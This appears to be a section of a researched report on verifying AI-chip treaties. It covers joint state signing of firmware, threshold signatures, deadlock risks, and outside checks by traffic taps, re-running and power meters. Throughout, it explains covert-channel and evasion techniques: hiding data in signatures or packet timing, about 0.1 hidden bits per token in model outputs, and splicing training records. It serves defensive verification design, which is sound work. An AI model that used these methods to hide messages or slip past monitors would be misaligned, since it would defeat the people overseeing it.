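Signatures can also leak the host's secrets. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have checked digital signatures that the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry a hidden message, which he called a subliminal channel. The first versions carried only a couple of bits, but ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so a few messages might have revealed a missile's location. The United States never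 used the scheme. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons said this was because of its high cost, not the flaw he had found.

One of the signature schemes he studied shows how the channel works. The signer has a secret key *u* and publishes a prime number *p*, a base *g* and the public key *K* = *g*^*u* mod *p*. ("Mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*.) To sign a message *m*, the signer does the following:

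1. Choose a secret random number *r* and compute *x* = *g*^*r* mod *p*.
2. Find the *y* for which *m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).
3. Send *m* with the signature (*x*, *y*).

Anyone can check that *K*^*x* × *x*^*y* equals *g*^*m* mod *p*. But a dishonest signer can put a secret message in place of the random *r*. An accomplice who knows *u* recovers it by solving the equation in step 2 for *r*. With the toy values *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and *u* = 7, the message 11 and the hidden number 3 give the signature (10, 17). The host sees a valid signature on a harmless message, while the accomplice solves 11 = 7 × 10 + 17*r* mod 22 to get *r* = 3.

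Simmons wrote in 1998 that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature, which is enough for a typical encryption key. Suppose A supplies a verification chip for B's data centre, and B reads every report before sending it on. Even if the reports contained only the agreed figures, one of their signatures could give A the key that encrypts B's model weights. To prevent this, the two states could choose a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature.

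A signature on a firmware update could carry a hidden command into the data centre, even to an air-gapped machine. The signer could produce many valid signatures for the same update and pick one that ends in a prearranged pattern. Hostile firmware already on the chip could treat that pattern as a command.

### The IAEA's rules for shared equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, sometimes shares measuring equipment with the company that runs the site. This saves money and reduces exposure to radiation, but it gives the operator a chance to tamper. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the agency's conditions. The head of its safeguards department must approve each arrangement, and specialists must look for ways to defeat the equipment as it will be used at the site. The equipment stays under seal, and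 the operator can access it only when the IAEA is present. The IAEA must also approve and install every upgrade and software patch.

The agency plans for an opponent with the resources of a state. This opponent knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, and can probably get a copy to practise on. It may know of unpublished flaws, and it can make exact counterfeits of any part it damages while breaking in. Operators often find the restrictions frustrating and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that in many cases the trust operators want would let them alter the equipment or the data.

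Ten years later, *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) still listed the department head's approval and an independent search for vulnerabilities among the requirements. The paper also describes a device that copies an operator's sensor signal byte by byte, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends the copy securely to the inspectors. Engineers have tested the device at Springfields, a British nuclear site.

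Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe the Red Box, a related design for monitoring nuclear warheads. It can confirm that data came from genuine monitoring equipment before signing them. It then sends the signed data to the host, which reviews them and forwards them to the monitor.

An approver is a party whose signature a device requires before it accepts an update. The IAEA is in effect the only approver for its shared equipment, although it uses seals and its own staff rather than signatures. This is reasonable for an international agency that does not run the sites it inspects. Treaty parties A and B, however, would each inspect equipment that the other runs, and neither would accept the other as sole approver.

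### Separate signatures and shared keys

Under k-of-n signing, an update is valid only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. There are two ways to build this.

In the simpler scheme, each party has its own key, and the chip stores all *n* public keys. The chip checks each signature and counts the valid ones.

In the other, called a threshold signature, the parties hold shares of a single key. Suppose that A, B and a third state, C, want a two-of-three rule. The secret key *s* is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis:

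*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*

Here *a* is a random number, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. A holds *f*(1), B holds *f*(2) and C holds *f*(3). A party with only one point learns nothing about *s*, because a line through that point could cross the vertical axis anywhere. Two points fix the line, so A and B can combine their shares to compute *s* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2).

A and B can sign without revealing their shares. In some schemes, the signature on a file is *s* × *H*, where *H* is a point on a curve that anyone can calculate from the file. A sends *f*(1) × *H* and B sends *f*(2) × *H*. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives the complete signature, *s* × *H*, without the whole key ever being in one place. The states also have to create the line together, because anyone who chose *s* alone could keep signing alone.

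| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | Every party's public key, and *k* | One public key |
| What the chip checks | Each signature in turn | One signature |
| Can others see who signed? | Yes | Usually not |
| Adding or removing a party | Every chip needs a new list of keys | The parties make new shares, and the chips stay the same |

A threshold signature suits chips that can check only one signature, if the vendor never had the whole key. But when a party leaves, the parties have to be sure that fewer than *k* of the old shares still exist, since any *k* of them could still sign updates. Separate signatures are probably better for a treaty, because inspectors can read the list of keys in the chip and a state that approved a hostile update cannot deny that its key was used.

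### The proposed update check

Petrie and Aarne propose joint signing in detail in the second and third reports of a 2025 series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Their chip design puts an AI accelerator and a guarantee processor in an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and anyone who can update it can change those rules.

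The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, gives a short program for checking updates with separate signatures. The guarantee processor receives the firmware and a list of signatures, each labelled with a signer's name. It then works as follows:

1. Hash the firmware, and start with an empty set of valid signers.
2. Take the next signature. Skip it if the named signer is not on the authorised list or is already in the set.
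3. Check the signature against that signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the set.
4. Accept the firmware as soon as the set contains *k* signers.
5. Reject the firmware if the signatures run out first.

Without the check for repeated names in step 2, one state could submit its own signature *k* times. Inspectors would also have to confirm that no public key appears on the list under two names. The program does not check the version number, so the chip needs rollback protection as well.

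In the report's scheme, an update can change the list of signers, the value of *k* or the checking program. This lets the parties admit a new member or replace a leaked key. But one hostile update could also make A the only signer, and no later vote by the others could undo that. The report suggests requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. For example, a treaty could require every party's signature to change the signing rules, but fewer to adjust a number within a fixed range.

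Owners can install updates when they like if the chips only report what they are doing, because each chip's report identifies the rules in force. But if the chips are supposed to enforce the rules, an owner could avoid a stricter rule by not installing the update that contains it. The second report proposes preventing this with licences that the accelerator needs to keep running. Each licence specifies the lowest firmware version it permits, and staff can carry the licence into an air-gapped building.

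In the third report, Aarne and Petrie put the time limit in the update itself:

- **Approval.** Every approver has to sign each update. The approvers are major states or groups of states, and the factory puts their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
- **Expiry.** Each update works for a limited time, for example three months. If the owner has not installed a newer one by then, the chip locks.
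- **Extension.** A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current update.

### An example with three states

Suppose that A, B and C each have one key, and that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being misused to sign a particular bad update. If the three chances are independent, the update passes a three-of-three rule with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. Under a two-of-three rule, either exactly two keys or all three could be misused:

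3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Suppose a genuine flaw needs a patch, and each state signs it with probability 0.9. The same formulas give a 0.729 probability that the patch is approved if all three states must sign, and 0.972 if any two are enough.

| Rule | A bad update passes | A needed patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Two of three | 0.00725 | 0.972 |
| Three of three | 0.000125 | 0.729 |

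On these numbers, requiring two of three signatures stops more bad updates and blocks fewer needed patches than relying on a single signer. Requiring all three makes a bad update 58 times less likely to get through than requiring two, but it blocks more than a quarter of the patches that everyone needs.

Expiry makes those blocked patches much more serious. If updates expired every three months and nobody could extend them, a three-of-three system would avoid locking its chips for a year only if all four updates passed, which has a probability of 0.729⁴, or 28 per cent. If any two of the three states could extend the old update, and each agreed to do so with probability 0.9 regardless of the vote on the new one, the chips would lock in a given quarter with probability 0.271 × 0.028, or about 0.8 per cent. The chance of a year without a lock would then rise to about 97 per cent.

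The assumption of independence is doubtful if two of the states are allies. A and C might share intelligence, buy the same equipment for storing their keys, or agree to act together, as the CIA and West German intelligence did when they bought Crypto AG. In the extreme case, C's key is misused whenever A's is. A bad update then passes the two-of-three rule with probability 0.05, as if A were the only signer. Under three of three, a bad update still needs B's key, so the probability is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, which is 20 times the figure for independent keys.

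B therefore has a reason to insist on unanimity regardless of these estimates. If two of the three keys were enough, B would have to trust that A and C will never combine against it, whereas requiring all three means no update can pass unless someone uses B's key.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. They say that when states have different numbers of votes, a state with at least *n* − *k* votes can block an update alone. The correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. In a two-of-three system, for example, *n* − *k* is 1, but a state with one vote cannot stop the other two from approving an update.

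### Deadlock and hostages

If a treaty's chips lock when negotiations fail, every approver can threaten to disable them by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could demand large concessions in return for signing. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

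Extensions are their main reply, but it is hard to decide how many signatures an extension should need. The table shows the options for three approvers who cannot agree on a new update.

| Signatures needed to extend | States that must refuse to cause a shutdown | States that could extend old firmware secretly |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

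With the majority rule, A and C could coerce B by refusing to sign an extension. That would lock their own chips as well as B's, unless they signed an extension and withheld it from B. To prevent this, the chips could accept only extensions that appear in full in a transparency log, where B could fetch them.

A majority rule doesn't help if A and B are the only parties to the treaty, because a majority of two is both. If an extension needs both signatures, either state can shut down all the chips by withholding its own, but if it needs only one, either state can keep its own chips on the old firmware. The proposal therefore works properly only with at least three approvers, and B would want the third to be independent of A.

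Aarne and Petrie also suggest a fallback that would let an expired chip run small or previously approved jobs instead of locking completely. This would weaken any threat to withhold a signature, and hospitals or banks could keep using approved models during a dispute. They think the fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. The second report adds that nobody could patch a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

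Some negotiators might welcome the power to shut everything down, since AI development would then continue only while all the major states agreed to it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible if the veto covered chips for AI research but not chips that run existing models. Under the proposal, B would no longer have to fear an update it did not sign, but its chips would need regular signatures from foreign governments to keep working.

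### Slow patches in an emergency

If an attacker is already exploiting a flaw, each day the treaty parties spend negotiating over the patch gives the attacker more time to use it. When approval must be unanimous, the patch waits for the slowest party. If three states need 5, 12 and 30 days to examine a patch, it passes after 30 days if all three must approve it and after 12 if two are enough.

Circulating the patch also reveals the flaw to every approver while all the chips still have it. A could use the patch to develop an exploit and attack B's data centre before B had finished its review. The approvers could reduce this risk by examining the patch together in one place and releasing it as soon as they had signed it.

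A faster procedure for urgent patches could also let a hostile update through. It would be safer to limit that procedure to narrow changes, such as turning off a faulty feature, and let a smaller majority approve them. The parties can also choose shorter lifetimes while the firmware is new and likely to contain mistakes. Aarne and Petrie mention one month for the first versions. But a short lifetime means collecting more signatures each year, which creates more chances for a deadlock.

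Even if the treaty parties sign a patch promptly, chip owners can put off installing it until the old version expires. A state that delays on purpose may be the last one still able to break a new rule that the patch enforces.

### Signing two versions at once

A state could also cheat as an approver. After all three states sign a stricter update, A could secretly sign an extension of the older, looser one and use it in some of its data centres. A could do this alone if an extension needs only one signature. The chips cannot detect that a newer update exists.

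Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies. The treaty can require more signatures for an extension, though this makes hostage-taking easier. The chips can prove to the other states which version they are running. Rollback protection can stop them from switching back. The proof works only for chips that the other states know about and can query, so A could say that some had been lost in transit and run them in a secret building.

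The remaining remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. Such a device might also settle disputes about who signed what. A signature proves that a state approved an update, but according to the second report, a state would need evidence from every device that holds its key to prove that it did not approve one.

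### States without a vote

If only the most powerful states hold signing keys, smaller states have little reason to join the treaty, because others could change the rules on their chips or let the firmware expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could act together as one approver. The group would then need its own rule for deciding when to sign.

Giving every state a key would be fairer, but requiring all of them to sign becomes impractical as their number grows. If each of ten states independently signs a needed patch with probability 0.9, all ten sign only 35 per cent of the time. Any state could also block a new restriction, so the rules would tend to reflect the views of whichever state worried least about AI.

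A large group could use votes instead. Aarne and Petrie point out that a supermajority might then pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. They consider rules forbidding such changes in advance, but a chip can enforce only precise rules, and "do not disadvantage any particular state" is hard to define precisely.

### Signers who do not understand the code

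The figures above concern the misuse of keys. An honest state may also sign a hostile update because its engineers missed the planted flaw. Suppose that each state's reviewers independently have a 50 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw. The update then gets enough signatures with probability 0.125 if all three states must sign, and 0.5 if any two are enough. If the reviewers had the same training and use the same tools, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the figures will be worse.

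A state with no chip engineers is in an even weaker position. It can refuse every update, which blocks useful patches, or copy another state's decision, which gives that state an extra vote. If any two of three states could approve an update and C always followed A, A could get updates approved without B's consent. B would be better off if A and B both had to sign.

The best response is to give the signers less code to understand. A guarantee processor can run much smaller firmware than a GPU, and the series proposes making it open source. With reproducible builds, a state could also rely on independent reviewers of the source code. The treaty could also pay for a shared laboratory and give each state enough time to use it, though this would delay patches. Reviewers could still miss a well-hidden flaw. But a vendor or government can now plant one without anyone else's approval, and under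 joint signing it would have to get the flaw past several hostile teams.

### Ways around the signatures

Joint signing protects a chip only if there is no other way to change what the chip runs. Suppose that the guarantee processor follows the three-of-three rule, but its boot ROM also accepts the vendor's old key, which has a 5 per cent chance of misuse. The probability of a bad update is then:

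1 − (1 − 0.000125) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.0501

This is almost the same as with the vendor's key alone, so the other signatures have achieved nothing. Existing chips show several places where such a second route could be:

- **A second key.** A forgotten vendor key in a chip with several key slots, such as OpenTitan, could approve new firmware alone.
- **A debug unlock.** A vendor-signed debugging module like the one for Intel's management engine could forge a treaty chip's reports without changing the jointly signed firmware.
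- **Unsigned microcode.** A flaw like AMD's EntrySign in the guarantee processor would let its operator change how the jointly signed program behaved.
- **A check that covers the wrong code.** On a device with the flaw that Binarly found in Supermicro's BMCs, three genuine signatures would be no better than one.

Inspectors would therefore have to examine the ROM, the fuses and the debug connections before relying on the signatures.

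Other components are harder to deal with. Joint signing of the guarantee processor's firmware would not stop NVIDIA from signing new firmware for the GPU beside it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes placing the guarantee processor directly in the path of the accelerator's data, so that it could check the work without trusting the accelerator's internal operation. This would help the verifier, but an update signed by NVIDIA alone could still disable B's GPUs.

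If inspectors find no second route, the argument's first premise is false for that component, because the vendor's signature is no longer enough to install an update. The vendor can still refuse to write a patch. The approvers could write their own if they had the source code and design documents, so a treaty should require the vendor to hand these over at the start.

### No known adoption

No government or chip vendor appears to have adopted update signing controlled jointly by states. The nearest established practice is the IAEA's control over patches to shared equipment, and the nearest commercial design is Caliptra's rule that vendor and owner must both sign firmware. Neither gives rival governments joint control over AI chip firmware.

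The 2025 series is a research proposal, and its second report estimates that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. It says the hardware would probably have to be in large-scale use by 2027 to reach its full potential, because companies will build so many data centres before 2030. But it estimates that new accelerators with the technology built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace older ones in advanced AI development. Adding separate parts to existing machines would be faster, though an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.

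Old chips are another obstacle, since a chip that can check only the vendor's key may never be able to check anyone else's. Tolk and Zendel reported the same difficulty with nuclear instruments, where adding authentication to a finished design had proved expensive and was sometimes perhaps impossible. Unless governments come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, Aarne and Petrie do not expect them to build anything like their proposed system.

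## Checks that do not rely on the chip's own firmware

Joint signing limits what a vendor can install, but only on chips designed to check several signatures. Two states that sign a treaty could instead assume that the firmware in every AI chip may be hostile, and check the chips' work from outside. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI-safety organisation), takes this approach. In this design, neither state trusts a digital device it did not make domestically, even after inspecting it.

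Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how its transistors conduct. The change added no circuits and left the layout as designed, so an inspector would be very unlikely to see it, even with an electron microscope.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, only one of which relies on security features inside the AI chips. Two layers use outside equipment. One taps the connections between machines to copy the data passing through them, and the other uses sensors to measure things such as power. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start these three soonest, but a violator might evade them by involving only a few loyal employees.

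### What each outside check can establish

In the table, A runs the data centre and B is the verifier.

| Check | What it could show | What it would miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic at the edge of the site | What data entered and left | Work whose results stay inside | A detailed design that still needs practical tests |
| Recording traffic between servers | Data exchanges that the declared work does not explain | Work within one server | Taps exist, but nobody has fully solved how to analyse the recordings |
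| Re-running a random sample | Whether the declared code and data give the declared results | Work that A did not declare | Limited experiments |
| Measuring power | Roughly how much computing took place | Which program ran | Meters exist, but converting power into computation is imprecise |
| Guarding the site | Whether anyone moved chips or bypassed the other equipment | What the chips computed | Nuclear inspectors have long experience of it |

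*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway at the edge of the site that hashes the data passing in each direction. The gateway sends B only the hashes, while A keeps the data. Later, B can choose some hashes at random and require A to put the matching data into a sealed facility for checking. A cannot substitute other data, because the hashes would not match.

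A might still hide messages in the timing of packets or in fields that ordinary traffic fills arbitrarily. The gateway therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. To generate each random number, both states commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither can choose the result.

Inside the data centre there is far more data to record. Links between chips can carry about a terabyte a second, and Baker and colleagues say engineers would have to replace or modify proprietary hardware to tap them. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much, still enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a recorder could keep only a random sample.

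*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that it is difficult to identify a program from its power use when a state is trying to deceive the verifier, and that limits on cabling are more promising. For example, B could allow fast links within groups of 128 chips but only slow links between groups. Each group could then answer text requests efficiently, but the groups could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing A's code.

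### One declared training job

Suppose that A trains a model on 1,000 servers for 30 days and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, every ten minutes. This divides the job into 4,320 segments. Cankaya's draft traces a request to a finished model, but most of its parts could be combined with Baker and colleagues' method for checking training:

1. **Preparation.** B's inspectors check the cables, cameras and power meters. B can also fill the servers' memory with random numbers and ask for parts of them back, which leaves no room for a hidden program. Cankaya estimates tens of minutes for a group of servers' working memory and hours for their drives.
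2. **Recording.** Taps hash the traffic while the meters run. A also sends B hashes of its code, training data and checkpoints. The taps have to surround the whole training cluster or sample the very fast traffic inside it.
3. **Re-running.** B picks segments at random. For each one, A puts the starting checkpoint, code and data into the sealed facility, where B's equipment repeats the training and compares the result with A's next checkpoint.
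4. **Accounting.** B checks whether the declared job explains the time that A's chips were running.

If A falsified a fraction *p* of the segments, *n* random checks would find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5 per cent falsified, 60 checks would find one about 95 per cent of the time. Those checks would take 10,000 server-hours, or 1.4 per cent of the original work, and 20 equally efficient servers could finish them in about three weeks.

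Random checks are much less likely to catch a single false segment. A could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one, leaving a mismatch only at the join. Sixty checks would have a 1.4 per cent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that take little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's numbers.

A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a hardware fault or small rounding differences between machines. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance how they would investigate a mismatch.

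For the accounting step, one of Baker and colleagues' methods estimates how many chip-hours the declared job should have needed:

*H* = *N* / (*R* × *u*)

*N* is the number of operations in the job, *R* is the most operations a chip could theoretically perform in an hour, and *u* is the highest share of that maximum that B thinks A could achieve. If the meters show the chips ran much longer than *H*, A may have used them for something else.

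### Which false reports would fail

B could easily detect some false firmware reports, such as false power readings from the baseboard management controllers, by checking them against its own meters. If the GPUs attested to the declared program while training another model, A would not have the right checkpoints for B's re-runs. A could produce them by running the declared program as well, but this would take extra power and time.

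A smaller hidden job might fit within the uncertainty of the estimate. If B assumes that *u* is 40 per cent but A secretly achieves 50 per cent, A can finish the declared job in 80 per cent of the expected chip-hours and use the other 20 per cent, or 144,000 server-hours in this example, for hidden work. If B assumes 50 per cent and A achieves only 40 per cent, A will be unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours even if it is honest.

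Hostile firmware could also affect the re-runs, since B may need the same vendor's chips to repeat the work efficiently. Cankaya proposes giving those chips only the starting data. A small device that B trusts keeps A's claimed result and compares it with the re-run's output, so the chips cannot copy the expected answer.

This does not expose a backdoor that alters the calculation in the same way on both sets of chips. B could run some samples on another supplier's hardware after A had adapted its code. B could also imitate the chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as normal operation, so it is practical only for tiny samples.

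Secrets can leak through ordinary outputs too. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with re-running, an AI system's answers could carry about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of a word). In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They considered a dishonest data-centre operator, but hostile vendor firmware might use the same channel if its author could collect the answers.

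Re-running the model exactly would make this harder because it would reveal any altered token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common software for running trained models can give repeatable results without using slower settings, if the checker has the right information about the original run. The result does not cover training.

If these checks worked well enough, replaceable firmware would no longer produce or control the evidence for the main verification result, so the argument's second premise would be false for that result. A vendor could still disable B's chips, because a meter can only record a shutdown.

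### Two processors from rival blocs

Outside checks could also use a verification device with two processors, one designed and made by each bloc. Aarne and Petrie suggest that both processors follow the same specification and receive the same data. In one version, the device locks if their outputs differ. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 per cent of the AI chip's cost to 10 per cent. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

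The pair of processors works well against a backdoor in one of them. If A's government makes its vendor sign an update that falsifies reports, the other processor still gives the true answer, and the device stops because the outputs differ. To falsify the report, A would also have to corrupt the other processor or the part that compares the outputs. That part needs an enclosure both blocs trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

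A backdoored processor could also leak information by varying when it sends a correct answer. To prevent this, the states would need to control the timing of answers as well as compare their contents.

**Matching flaws.** Comparing the two processors' outputs misses any mistake that both make in the same way. This could happen if the specification is wrong or both teams copied the same open-source code. Using separate teams, suppliers and software reduces the risk, but makes differences with no malicious cause more likely. A legitimate patch that changes the outputs could stop the device if one bloc installs it before the other.

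Pairing processors from two vendors makes it easier for a vendor to force a shutdown, because either one can stop the device by producing one wrong output. If each vendor had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so in a year, the chance of a shutdown would be about 4 per cent. Adding a third processor and a majority vote would let the device continue after one failure, but the states would have to agree on who makes the third processor.

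A mismatch could instead raise an alarm while the AI chips keep working. Cankaya's sealed facility does something similar with at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. If their verdicts differ, the facility releases no result and the states investigate. A saboteur could therefore use a disagreement to delay an audit, but not to turn off the data centre.

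### Recorders and meters have firmware too

One objection is that these systems replace one untrusted device with several. A recorder or digital power meter may have its own processor, firmware and vendor, and someone could misuse either device for espionage or sabotage. The servers that re-run A's work are a particularly attractive target because they handle A's model and training data.

Some of the equipment can be made simple enough to check without relying on firmware. An optical splitter, which copies the light in a fibre, can be little more than fused glass, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. A recorder that only hashes data can use fixed circuits with no replaceable program, but it also needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya says that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could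 both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The re-run servers have to be far more complex than those chips.

A chip made before the treaty was proposed is less likely to contain a backdoor designed to defeat the treaty, and its larger features may be easier to inspect. But an older chip may still contain general-purpose backdoors, and attackers have had longer to find its flaws. AMD's processors from before about 2011, for instance, accept unsigned microcode. Old equipment may also be fast enough to read a power meter but too slow to record traffic between AI servers.

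Buying devices at random helps against a vendor that wants to sabotage only the treaty's equipment. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so nobody could steer a compromised batch to one buyer. Random assignment does not help if every unit has the same flaw. It also fails if the vendor can later sign an update for the serial numbers the inspectors bought, so the devices should not accept updates from the vendor.

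Building equipment domestically is the best option for a state that can do it. B makes the recorder, and A monitors everything the recorder sends out. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a splitter on the outgoing fibre can give A the same bits that B receives. A hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the hashes match. A can also put its own device on the fibre to remove signals hidden in the timing or the light, while B uses another splitter to check that A has not changed the hashes.

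With this arrangement, each state has to trust only its own processors and a few optical parts that both states can inspect. A state without a chip industry would still have to trust a supplier. Guards would also have to make sure that no other cable or radio link bypassed the recorder.

Cankaya hopes to build the system mostly from existing parts and install it within months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the AI hardware it monitors. No complete system exists yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a small demonstration of their gateway in a few months, but they say specialists still need to test the gateway by trying to defeat it. Until the equipment is ready, states could inspect more often instead, but A would have to give foreign inspectors much more access to its data centres.
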